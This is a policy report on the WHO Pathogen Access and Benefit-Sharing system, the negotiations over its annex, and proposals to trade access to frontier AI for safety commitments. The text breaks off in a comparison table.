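# The WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system as a model for sharing AI

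## What the PABS system is and where it came from

The Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system is a planned international arrangement under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would supply the World Health Organization (WHO) with a share of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests, which would go to countries according to risk and need. WHO's member states outlined the system in Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. In November 2026 they were still negotiating the annex that would contain the working rules.

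The bargain is relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As with pandemic vaccines, a few companies in a few countries make these models, and everyone else depends on what those companies decide to sell. The PABS system is an attempt to secure a share of such a product in advance, by treaty and contract, in exchange for something the companies need. The word "access" has opposite meanings in the two settings. In PABS it means users' access to pathogen samples and sequences, which the providing countries give, whereas AI access, the permission and practical ability to use an advanced model, is what the receiving countries would get.

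### The dispute over bird flu samples

The idea of trading pathogens for vaccines became urgent in 2006, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people. H5N1 had appeared in Indonesian poultry in 2003 and in people in July 2005; by April 2009 the country had confirmed 141 human cases and 115 deaths. Until it stopped sharing, Indonesia sent its samples to a network of laboratories that WHO had set up in 1952. These laboratories identified viruses suitable for making vaccines and passed their findings to pharmaceutical companies, but the country that supplied a sample had no special claim on the resulting vaccine.

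The National Academies' *The Development of the PIP Framework* (2019) includes an account of what happened next from Makarim Wibisono, a professor at the Indonesian Defense University. Indonesia's health minister led a delegation to WHO to ask for a stockpile of vaccine, and learned that WHO had no process for supplying countries directly. On WHO's advice, the delegation approached the manufacturer of oseltamivir, an antiviral drug, but the company had already sold its output through advance purchase commitments and Indonesia would have to wait two years. In December 2006, the minister announced that Indonesia would send no more H5N1 samples to WHO's laboratories. The minister complained that vaccines made from developing countries' viruses were less likely to reach people in those countries.

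The refusal alarmed US officials. Vaccine makers need samples soon after an outbreak, and the officials feared a catastrophic pandemic if other countries also refused. Critics in the American press attacked what they called Indonesia's claim to "viral sovereignty". Wibisono replied that countries have sovereignty over biological material in their territory, including pathogens, and may ask for benefits in return for it. His argument rested on the Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, which establishes states' sovereign rights over the genetic resources within their borders. Lawyers use the term access and benefit-sharing (ABS) for an exchange in which the provider of a biological resource receives a share of what users gain from it.

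The Nagoya Protocol, a supplement to the Convention that took effect in October 2014, turned the principle into a general procedure. Anyone who wants to use a country's genetic resources has to agree with that country on benefits in return. For pathogens, the obvious drawback is delay. According to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, a company that makes commercial use of an influenza virus from a member country needs a separate agreement with that country within three months of receiving the virus. In 2009, before the Protocol, laboratories preparing vaccine strains had the new pandemic virus within days of its arrival at WHO's centres. National laws under the Protocol also differ widely, so a company would negotiate under different rules each time. A multilateral system is meant to avoid these problems by having countries and companies both deal with WHO, on standard terms that they have settled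 before any outbreak.

Those terms took years to settle. Indonesia resumed sharing virus samples in March 2007, after a two-day WHO meeting, and in May the World Health Assembly, where all WHO member states sit, opened a formal process. By 2009 the talks had stalled. As *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* recounts, developing countries wanted the standard contract for virus samples to specify the benefits recipients would owe and to deal with patents on the resulting products, while developed countries opposed both. The 2009 influenza pandemic came during this dispute, and unequal access to vaccines made the grievance worse.

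### How the PIP Framework works

Member states agreed in May 2011 on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, the direct precursor of the PABS system. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, such as H5N1, but not seasonal influenza or other pathogens. Because the Framework is a World Health Assembly resolution rather than a treaty, most of it is not legally binding, and the obligations that are binding come from contracts.

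The process begins when a national influenza centre, a laboratory designated by its country's health ministry, sends a virus to the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), the current name of the old WHO network. A contract called Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA1) governs transfers among laboratories in the network. Member states also consent to WHO passing their viruses to recipients outside it, and a public online database tracks each transfer.

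Vaccine companies and universities are outside the network, so to receive a virus from it they must sign another contract with WHO, called SMTA2. WHO's *Influenza* (2024) describes it as an advance supply contract, in which the recipient promises to deliver particular benefits later, chiefly when a pandemic comes. In the model contract that WHO put before the Assembly in 2011, recipients choose from a list of options, and how many they must choose depends on what they make. The table shows the options and the number of contracts of each kind in WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*.

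| Recipient | Required commitment | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of vaccines or antivirals | At least two of: donate at least 10% of pandemic vaccine output; reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices; donate antiviral courses; reserve antiviral courses at affordable prices; license technology to developing-country manufacturers on fair terms; license it free of royalties | 15 |
| Makers of other products, such as test kits | One of: donate kits; reserve kits at affordable prices; strengthen laboratories in developing countries; transfer technology to them; either of the licensing options above | 2 |
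| Universities, research institutes and others | None, though WHO invites contributions | 76 |

The 10% is negotiable within the model contract's range of 5% to 20%. A vaccine maker could also satisfy the contract without promising any vaccine, for example by donating antivirals and licensing technology. Most of the contracts in the table are with research institutions that don't have to contribute anything, though 29 of the 76 have offered something, usually training.

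Separately, companies that make influenza vaccines, medicines or tests and use the WHO network pay a yearly "partnership contribution", which totals US$28 million across the industry. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* explains that a yearly questionnaire identifies who should pay, and that each company's amount depends on its nature and capacity. Most of the money goes to strengthening laboratories, surveillance and planning in countries where these are weak, with a small part reserved for the next influenza pandemic. In 2017, WHO complained that some companies had paid late, according to Health Policy Watch's *New Draft Decision*.

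### What the Framework has delivered

By its fifteenth anniversary in 2026, the Framework had raised US$350 million and supported 86 countries, and WHO had signed more than 100 SMTA2 contracts. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that these contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. In the 2019 proceedings, Anne Huvos, who heads the Framework's secretariat, put the vaccine share at roughly 10%, or 400 million doses. In her 2026 *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, she calls the Framework "the world's first and only functioning" global system of its kind in public health.

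Countries have spent the money. The vaccines have been promised but not delivered, because they are due only in an influenza pandemic, and there has been none since the Framework began.

The promises might not hold. Rourke (2019), in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, analysed how the Framework and its contracts would work in a pandemic and concluded that they secure virus samples better than benefits. SMTA1 gets viruses to WHO and SMTA2 gets them to commercial users, but neither creates a direct or binding agreement between the country that supplied the virus and the company that uses it. If a company failed to deliver the benefits, the supplying country would have no contract to enforce and would have to rely on WHO. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* describes WHO's bargaining power as weaker than negotiators had expected.

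The model contract gives this worry some support. It provides for binding arbitration but leaves liability, duration, termination and governing law for the parties to agree case by case. The timing also favours the company, which gets the virus straight away but has to supply vaccine only when every government wants some. However, WHO reviews its contracts with manufacturers at least every four years to check that they are ready for use, and a company that broke a signed contract during a pandemic would presumably damage its reputation. Rourke's conclusion is based on legal texts rather than an observed failure, but the number of contracts signed does not refute it.

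The Framework also has a gap that technology has been widening. The duty to sign SMTA2 applies to physical virus material, and *Navigating the policy landscape* confirms that sequence data, the genetic code in digital form, fall outside the definition. A company that built a product from the sequence alone would owe WHO nothing. In 2019 Huvos considered this hypothetical for vaccines because of how regulators and manufacturers then worked, but warned that it could undermine the Framework if those practices changed.

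Huvos also doubted how widely the model could be applied. In influenza, interests happen to align because governments need vaccines, a good vaccine requires countries to share their viruses, and companies want to make and sell it. Many countries also recognised influenza as a serious problem before the negotiations began. Huvos thought the Framework's principles, such as equity and transparency, would be easier to copy than this alignment of interests.

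### COVID-19 and the case for a wider system

At the same workshop, Steven Solomon, WHO's principal legal officer, said that the world would need rules covering all pathogens but that it would probably take a crisis to start the negotiations. COVID-19 was the crisis that started them. The PIP Framework did not apply to coronaviruses, so WHO had no contracts entitling it to a share of the vaccines. Rich countries bought up much of the early supply through advance orders, and many poorer countries waited months longer for their first deliveries. Indonesia had faced the same problem when it tried to buy oseltamivir.

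Resolution WHA78.1, by which the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, records that member states were "deeply concerned by the inequities" that had hindered timely access to COVID-19 health products (WHO, 2025). The Agreement's preamble refers directly to these inequities. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that a fixed share of production was one of the main things developing countries wanted from the negotiations, and Article 12 of the Agreement includes a version of it.

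### What Article 12 provides

Article 12, as reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), acknowledges both sides of the Indonesian dispute. It recognises states' sovereign rights over their biological resources and stresses the need to share pathogens fast. Countries are to share materials and sequence information rapidly and, "on an equal footing", benefits are to be shared rapidly, fairly and equitably. The article gives this phrase some practical effect by requiring all elements of the system to come into operation simultaneously, so countries should not end up sending samples while the benefits are still under discussion.

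Including sequence information closes the gap in the PIP Framework, at least in principle. But it also means the system has to address both traceability and open access to data, and it is hard to trace the users of data that anyone can download.

Article 12 is also meant to address the differing national laws passed under the Nagoya Protocol. Each country that joins must review its own ABS rules so that conflicting or duplicate requirements do not apply to pathogens inside the system. However, a country need only change its rules "as it deems appropriate", and the Assembly's resolution reaffirms every state's right to pass its own ABS laws.

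The Agreement binds states and not companies. Companies would take on their duties by signing legally binding contracts with WHO, much as they do under the PIP Framework, and those duties would grow with the seriousness of the situation:

- **Outside an emergency**, the contracts would include options such as training and technical assistance, research cooperation, licences for manufacturers in developing countries, and technology transfer on terms both sides accept willingly. Some of these could also help in an outbreak that has not yet become an international emergency.
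- **In a public health emergency of international concern**, WHO's formal category for an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease, the annex must include options for access to vaccines, treatments and tests. Article 12 gives no percentage.
- **In a pandemic emergency**, a narrower category, the production share applies. The disease must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so, and it must call for coordinated international action.

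The annex must also provide for annual monetary contributions, but Article 12 sets no amount and does not specify who would pay.

Each participating manufacturer must give WHO "rapid access targeting 20% of their real time production" of vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen responsible. The 20% is a target, and the only firm minimum is a donation of 10% of production. The manufacturer reserves the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices, with flexibility according to its nature and capacity.

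Suppose a firm makes 100 million doses of a pandemic vaccine each month. It would donate at least 10 million of them to WHO and reserve up to 10 million more for WHO to buy. If it donated 15 million, it would need to reserve only 5 million to reach the target of 20 million. It could sell the other 80 million to other customers. "Real time" means that WHO would get its share as the doses are made, without waiting for the firm to fill earlier orders. If output rose to 150 million doses a month, the minimum donation would rise to 15 million.

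On paper, this is stronger than the PIP Framework, where donating vaccine is one of several options and the percentage can drop to 5%. But the reserved doses would still cost money, and Article 12 does not define an affordable price.

A larger uncertainty is which companies would owe anything. Article 12 fixes the size of the production share fairly precisely, but a footnote leaves "participating manufacturer" for the annex to define. If the annex required companies to sign a contract before using the pathogens and sequences, most large vaccine makers might have to take part, whereas under a voluntary system the share would apply only to companies that chose to join. The annex must also define which pathogens have pandemic potential, what materials and sequence information the system covers, the terms of the contracts, and WHO's role in running the system.

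None of this has legal effect yet. The Agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification, for the countries that have joined. Once it has been in force for a country for two years, that country may give notice to withdraw, and it leaves a year after giving notice. Disputes between countries go to arbitration only if those countries agree, and the body that will help with implementation must be "non-punitive". The contracts between WHO and the manufacturers would therefore be the most enforceable part of the system, so Rourke's doubts about the PIP contracts are relevant to it.

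## What governments and industry disagree about in the PABS annex

Negotiators began work on the annex in July 2025. They disagree mainly about when a company that uses a pathogen must commit to sharing the benefits. Most developing countries want the company to sign a contract before it receives a sample or a sequence. The European Union (EU) and other developed countries want scientists to get the data quickly and with few conditions, even if some users sign a contract later or not at all. Some critics reject the idea of trading access for benefits, and would make companies supply vaccines fairly whether or not they had used anyone's samples.

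### The case for binding contracts

Two overlapping blocs lead the developing countries. The Africa Group speaks for WHO's African region and a few neighbouring states, while the Group for Equity has 33 members, including Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. Together they represent more than 80 countries and 75% of the world's population, according to Shashikant and Ramakrishnan's *WHO* (2026), a report for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries.

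The blocs base their argument on COVID-19. Caribbean states told the July 2026 session that small islands had shared samples and sequences promptly but were among the last to get vaccines because they had little purchasing power. They saw no reason to expect better from voluntary measures next time. The blocs therefore want standard contracts whose terms everyone knows before an outbreak, and they submitted drafts in December 2025. They also want manufacturers to pay a subscription, transfer technology, and grant non-exclusive licenses for pandemic products.

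EU negotiators call this approach "transactional". At the September session, Indonesia answered that there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

The blocs also worry that every country that joins would have to share pathogens, while companies would have duties only if they signed. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, proposes that countries' obligations take effect only once manufacturer participation reaches a minimum level. This would keep countries from having to share samples before any vaccine makers had joined, but it would also let manufacturers delay the whole system by staying out.

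Developing countries have shown some flexibility on the form of the contracts. Pakistan's negotiator, Adeel Mumtaz Khokhar, accepted in April 2026 that nobody can know at the start of research which products it will lead to. He said developing countries would consider a "basic contract" for access, followed by a full PABS contract if the user developed a vaccine, treatment or test (Cullinan, 2026, *Developed Countries Propose 'Hybrid' Model Ahead of Pandemic Agreement Talks*).

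### The case for open science and flexible terms

The EU and other industrialised countries object to requiring everyone to sign a full contract from the earliest stage of research. They argue that rigid terms could slow research, burden smaller companies most, and encourage companies and scientists to bypass the system (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Many people who download a sequence will never make a product, and most contracts under the PIP Framework are with research institutions that don't have to provide anything in return.

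This case depends largely on manufacturers' willingness to sign. The production share in Article 12 applies only to participating manufacturers, so strict terms that few companies accepted might yield fewer vaccines than looser terms that most accepted. In its slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), the EU asks negotiators to compare the proposal with today's fragmented arrangements rather than with "an idealized system that may not attract the actors needed". The EU is predicting how companies will behave, and its prediction also gives them a reason to hold out for easier terms.

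Supporters of flexibility also point to how scientists already share data. In 2026, Swiss-based researchers published hantavirus sequence data on Pathoplexus without restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers published Ebola virus sequence data on the same database but restricted how others could use it. Adam Strobeyko of the Geneva Graduate Institute discusses both cases in Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*, which concludes that a single governance model for all pathogen databases is technically and legally impossible.

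Khokhar asked, "What new system are we creating here?" He objected that the annex changes very little if everyone may go on sharing as they like.

### One sequence under two models

At the July 2026 session, the Africa Group presented a "federated model" and the EU a "hybrid model". Suppose a national laboratory in Africa finds a dangerous new virus and sequences it. Under both models, the laboratory would label the sample and the sequence with a unique persistent identifier, a code that stays with them as they move between users. The physical sample would go through a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, and recipients would sign a binding transfer agreement. The sequence would be shared quite differently.

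Under the federated model, the sequence would stay in a database of the country's choice, ideally a national one. A vaccine maker would register with a central WHO hub, accept the terms of use, and receive a single credential. The company would also accept a data access agreement with the country or regional database and sign a contract with WHO. According to *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), that contract would commit the company to donate 10% of the resulting products and supply another 10% at cost, a more specific term than the "affordable prices" in Article 12.

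The company would then send its analysis to the hub, which would pass it to the database to run there. The company would get back results such as comparisons between viruses, family trees and model outputs, but could download the raw sequence only if the country allowed it. The Africa Group's slides, *Federated Model* (2026), estimate that a query would take about 5 to 30 minutes and cite a European network for human genomic data that already works this way across 22 countries. Authorisation would be faster still in a declared emergency.

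Those times partly address the EU's worry about delay, but they cover only the computation, not the signing of contracts. A company could start at once if it had signed before the outbreak, but would otherwise have to wait. Designing a vaccine from genetic code also normally requires the code itself, so countries would probably have to permit some downloads. After that, they would be relying on the contract rather than on custody of the data.

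Under the hybrid model, the country would first choose one of three ways to share the sequence, which the EU describes as traffic lights. With a green light, the vaccine maker would need no benefit-sharing contract. With an orange light, it would promise to sign one, and with a red light, it would have to sign before getting the sequence. The country would then place the sequence in a WHO-recognised database, either one that registers its users or one that does not.

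If the country chose a green light and an open database, the vaccine maker could click to accept the terms of use and download the sequence without giving its name. It would have an incentive to sign a PABS contract but would not have to. If the country chose a red light, the vaccine maker's position would be much closer to the federated model. Because the country chooses, the EU can say that no country would have to share openly. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan reply that the green option separates access from benefits, contrary to Article 12's "equal footing", and that the orange option sets no deadline for signing a contract and no penalty for failing to.

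Another problem with the hybrid model is that countries would compete. If one country insisted on a red light and its neighbour published the same virus's sequence under a green one, a company could use the neighbour's sequence. The federated model is meant to prevent this by allowing access only through its own route, but it could not stop countries outside the system from publishing sequences.

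### Whether anyone can trace a sequence

Negotiators now widely accept persistent identifiers but disagree about their purpose. An identifier can show which country and laboratory a sequence came from, but it creates no obligation by itself and can't show who downloaded the sequence from an anonymous database. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan argue that unless users register, WHO would have to track down thousands of them and then persuade them to pay for sequences they already had.

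Registration can be compatible with open science. During the pandemic, many scientists used GISAID, a database that requires registration, for coronavirus sequences. Pathoplexus reportedly told negotiators that registration was not necessarily against its values.

Even with registered users, it may be hard to prove that a particular sequence led to a particular product. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an advocacy group, makes this argument in most detail. Researchers combine pathogen sequences with clinical, environmental and other data, and having to track each sequence through every later use could discourage them from pooling their data. AI makes the link between sequence and product harder to prove. Love (2026) explains in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that the parameters of a model trained on millions of viral sequences reflect patterns across all of them, rather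 than storing each one as a separate record, and change with further training. If the model then proposes a vaccine component, nobody can normally show that one country's sequence was the cause.

This is a serious objection to any rule under which a company owes benefits only if WHO can prove use. It is a weaker objection to a contract that a company signs in advance and that covers all its products for the pathogen. WHO would then need to know what the company made, but not which sequence it used. But a company that can get the pathogen elsewhere has little reason to sign.

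At the November session, Pakistan argued on behalf of the Eastern Mediterranean region that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access under agreed rules (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Companies may pay something for legal certainty and a reliable supply of samples. How much they would pay presumably depends on the outbreak. COVID-19 spread so widely that samples were easy to find, whereas a virus confined to one country would give that country a much stronger bargaining position.

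### The United States and its bilateral deals

The United States has created another way to bypass the system. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the US government announced that it would leave WHO and stopped taking part in the negotiations. The 2025 *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* reports suggestions that the US absence at first contributed to a more constructive mood in the talks.

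Since then, however, the US has pursued its own exchange of pathogens for benefits. In September 2025 it announced a global health strategy under which it negotiates separate agreements with countries that receive its health aid, including money for HIV and malaria programmes. By late April 2026, it had signed nearly three dozen. Such agreements would require countries to share pathogen samples and data with the US government in return for aid. The South Centre argued in *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) that the arrangement would leave African countries more vulnerable in the next pandemic.

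In November 2025, Zimbabwe, speaking for 50 African states, called for all PABS samples and sequences to flow "exclusively" through the WHO system (Health Policy Watch, *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement*). But the deals put many of the same governments under pressure to promise pathogens to the US government. If the US then passed the pathogens on to American vaccine makers, those companies might not need to sign a PABS contract.

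Suerie Moon, also of the Geneva Graduate Institute, compares the bilateral deals to termites in a house still under construction. The deals show that pathogens have some bargaining value, since a rich government is offering aid for them. But a country that depends on that aid for HIV treatment can hardly hold out for better terms.

### Attaching the duty to sales instead

KEI proposes to solve these problems by delinking, which means securing fair supply of medical products without making it a condition of sharing pathogens. Love's first reason is that companies will often be able to get a pathogen without the PABS system, so the threat of withholding it is unreliable. The second is that science moves faster when researchers can share and combine data freely, so everyone loses something when access is conditional.

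KEI's proposed text would have each country in the Agreement require any manufacturer that wanted to register or sell a pandemic product there to show a binding supply agreement with WHO, consistent with Article 12's production share. The requirement would cover only products for the pathogen causing the emergency, and would apply whether or not the manufacturer had used PABS samples or sequences.

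The vaccine maker in the earlier example would need a contract with WHO to sell the vaccine in a participating country, even if it had downloaded the sequence anonymously, received a sample through the US government, or taken the virus from a patient in its own country. Love argues that a company can't replace a large national market the way it can replace its source for a virus.

Developing countries mainly object that delinking would take away their leverage. Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 samples got results because other countries needed the samples. In September 2026, Pakistan told negotiators that "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance" could not replace the link between access and benefits. This is a good objection to a version of delinking that relies on generosity, but KEI's version would be mandatory and would still allow WHO to contract for access to pathogens.

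The harder question is who would enforce the rule. Leverage would shift from countries with pathogens to countries with large markets, including the EU members that have resisted strict contracts. The US, as a non-member, would have no duty to apply the rule at home, but American companies would have to meet it when selling in participating countries. Love reports that the opposition comes from governments that don't want to enforce the allocations or don't believe others will.

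Governments would also have to enforce the rule during a pandemic, when few would be likely to refuse an effective vaccine because its manufacturer had not signed a contract with WHO. Love concedes that states may ignore the obligation in a crisis, but notes that this is true of any PABS system. The rule would probably work best if regulators checked for contracts well before an emergency.

Namibia's negotiator, Taime Sylvester, has suggested that the governments and foundations that pay for most research in developing countries could make compliance with PABS a condition of their grants. The EU's research programme already requires compliance with the Nagoya Protocol.

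### What companies would owe before a pandemic

Article 12 leaves open how much companies would have to contribute in a public health emergency of international concern that is not a pandemic emergency. Developing countries want firm commitments for these emergencies and for early outbreaks too, because both are much more common than pandemics and a country may have to share its pathogens long before anyone declares a pandemic.

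Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that at the September session some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency, but would not commit to supplying products during one. A delegate from a developing country responded that governments would not accept obligations to share pathogens on those terms. However, in the talks before the missed May 2026 deadline, the EU had shown limited acceptance of some structured benefit-sharing in international emergencies, which may help negotiators reach agreement. They have not settled how much companies would owe or on what terms.

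Payments and technology transfer are also unresolved. Some countries think companies' annual payments should cover only the cost of running the system, while others want payments to reflect what companies earn from the products. Governments agree that more countries should be able to manufacture vaccines, but disagree on how to get companies to transfer the technology.

### Where the talks stand

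The negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026. Their sixth session, extended from March, ended on 1 May without an agreement. On 22 May, the World Health Assembly gave them up to another year and expanded their task to include developing "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". That wording favours the developing countries, but it leaves open whether the annex will contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to use in separate negotiations.

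The federated and hybrid models followed in July, but neither won general support. In September, negotiators returned to the draft text and made some progress on narrower questions. The table separates the points on which positions had begun to converge by early October from those still in dispute. The middle column describes shared ideas and provisional wording, none of which has been adopted.

| Question | Emerging common ground | Still in dispute |
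|---|---|---|
| Which pathogens does the system cover? | A list, plus criteria for new pathogens | Whether the list and criteria set the limits of the system or leave room for others |
| What must a country do when it finds one? | Assess the risk, notify WHO, and share through designated bodies | Whether these steps are legal duties, and whether notice is due within 24 hours of identification or only after a risk assessment |
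| Where do sequences go? | Databases that WHO recognises, with persistent identifiers | Whether users must register, and whether they can download raw data |
| Who gives expert advice? | A PABS advisory group | Its powers and whom it reports to |

The ninth session ran from 2 to 13 November 2026. France's Anne-Claire Amprou, who had co-chaired the final stage of talks on the Pandemic Agreement itself, returned as co-chair. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that her co-chair, Brazil's Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, but the session ended without agreement. Further rounds are due in January, February and March 2027, and member states have reaffirmed that they intend to finish in time for the May Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement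 PABS Annex* (2026).

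## Proposals to trade access to frontier AI for something in return

No developed proposal for sharing frontier AI appears to use the PABS system as its template. The closest parallel is a footnote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), where Belfield observes that many international agreements look like "deals". His examples are the Convention on Biological Diversity, its Nagoya Protocol, and its Cartagena Protocol on biosafety, under which developing countries offer genetic resources or safer practices and receive benefits in return.

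Belfield suggests in a footnote that developing countries might bring two things to a similar deal on AI. One is data, since the public text and images that companies train their models on may be comparable to genetic resources. The other is safety, because AI misuse in a poorer country could harm richer ones, just as a biosafety failure there could. Belfield leaves open how much bargaining power this would give them.

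Most other proposals for an exchange would give AI access to countries that agreed to control dangerous AI, and they usually cite nuclear agreements or foreign aid as precedents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead cites the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as a precedent for sharing computing power, algorithms, data and applications across borders.

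In all these proposals, poorer countries would receive access to AI instead of giving access to pathogens, so the richer side would be the one worried about losing control of a shared resource. The Africa Group's federated model for PABS addresses the same worry about pathogen sequences. Health Policy Watch quotes this line from the proposal: "Access is granted, the resource is not." AI companies already work this way when they sell access to a model over the internet. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the company's servers, and the customer gets only the output.

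### What countries could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing the resources for developing AI, sharing the use of finished systems, and sharing money. These correspond roughly to technology transfer, vaccine sharing, and companies' annual payments in PABS.

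The resources for developing AI include computing power, training data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They offer a country the most independence, because its own developers could build models for local languages and needs. But someone could also use them to build a dangerous system, and advanced chips are of limited use to a country without engineers or reliable electricity. Subsidising cloud computing is safer than handing over chips, because the provider can monitor the work and withdraw the service.

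Access to AI spares a country the cost of developing its own model, and companies often have a commercial reason to offer it. They can provide it through an app, through a programming interface that local developers can build products on, or by publishing the model's weights for anyone to download. A company can block certain uses of an app or interface, or cut off a user, but it cannot recall weights once they are published.

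Price and infrastructure limit the value of AI access. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection.

Money is the most flexible of the three, since the recipient can spend it on AI or anything else. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits to pay for foreign aid, or set up a fund that held shares in AI companies and distributed the dividends. Shareholders and taxpayers might well resist these plans. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

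Dennis and colleagues also consider whether AI benefit-sharing might be unnecessary because markets will spread the technology anyway. When they wrote, OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states, though not in parts of Ukraine, and the best freely downloadable models were fairly close to the best private ones. The argument is reasonable for products that companies want to sell everywhere, but weaker for models that a company or its government decides to hold back.

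### AI access in exchange for safety commitments

The idea of using AI access as an incentive dates back at least to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023). The paper describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves poorly. Countries could earn membership by agreeing to regulate AI more strictly or to limit its military development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a similar suggestion by Maas and Villalobos to use market access and benefit-sharing to persuade countries to join a framework convention. This is a broad treaty to which members can add detailed protocols later.

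Countries may need an incentive to adopt common safety standards because they may benefit from the standards while preferring that others carry the burden. A country with a small AI industry might also fear that the standards would stop the industry from growing. Dennis and colleagues argue that making benefits conditional on cooperation could make countries more willing to adopt the standards. They mention Atoms for Peace, the US programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers, as a possible model.

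Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, considers the exchange from the US government's point of view. The US would offer other governments economic aid, security assurances or monitored use of its private frontier models. In return, allies would take steps at home to prevent the spread of weaponised AI. A rival might receive specialised models mainly useful for defence if it stopped certain high-risk development and did not steal the weights of American models.

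The US could limit the risks by adjusting what it offered. It might share a medical model instead of a general-purpose one, or a model one to three generations behind its best. It could also slow the service down, filter the answers, or keep the ability to end access at any time.

Justen doubts that such benefits would persuade a country to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. To persuade it, the US might have to share power, for example by letting the other government use the best US models without monitoring or take part in decisions about developing them. Otherwise, a country such as China might stop its own work, and the US might then break the agreement and keep the technology to itself.

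The US would prefer to offer something it can take back, but a country that gives up its own programme needs something it can rely on. Justen suggests ways to make American promises more credible, including international inspections, penalties that both sides agree in advance, and steps small enough to reverse. For instance, China could halt a programme without dismantling it, and restart if the US defaulted. Justen concedes that these measures may all fail if AI eventually makes one country so powerful that it can break its promises with few consequences.

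Sharing might also reduce or increase competition between countries. A government that expects a reliable share of the benefits has less reason to race to build its own frontier model. But if the shared technology brings it closer to the leader, it may decide that the race is worth entering. Dennis and colleagues say that some models of AI competition predict this second effect, so what the leader shared would matter a good deal.

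Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor whether countries follow agreed safeguards for frontier AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied could import the most advanced AI chips. This would be easier to enforce than Justen's exchange, because chips are physical goods, only a few companies can make them, and governments already control their export. However, Belfield assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on very large amounts of computing power, and acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms changed this.

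Belfield also describes a joint project in which the US and its allies would train frontier models together. Members could use the models through an API, or licensed organisations in each country could hold the weights under inspection, much as nuclear power stations hold enriched uranium. The US would probably make the main decisions. Developing countries outside the alliance have no defined share in this plan, and Belfield discusses their claims only in the footnote about "deals".

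### Sharing AI under conditions of safety

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford starts from the needs of what it calls Global Majority countries, mainly those of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework's aims include redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Justen instead treats non-proliferation as something other countries would provide in return for benefits.

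The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) draws on a workshop to give more specific recommendations for the February 2026 AI summit in India. Participating countries would build a shared public infrastructure of downloadable models, multilingual datasets and computing credits, with India's national supercomputers as a possible first hub. Experts from Global Majority countries would lead a review of the benefits and harms of AI in use there.

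The Initiative also recommends patent pools and licences with different terms for different users, citing their success in widening the supply of medicines. In a patent pool, companies license their patents through a single body so that other manufacturers can make the product. These arrangements resemble the technology-transfer part of PABS more than its exchange of pathogens for vaccines. They might also achieve less for AI than they did for medicines, because AI companies can keep their model weights and training methods secret instead of patenting them.

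The proposals differ considerably in how clearly they identify an enforcer:

| Proposal | Who would give what | Who would receive it, and on what condition | Who would enforce the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | An international body would distribute safe AI systems | Member countries, if they accepted stricter regulation or military limits | The governance regime that members joined |
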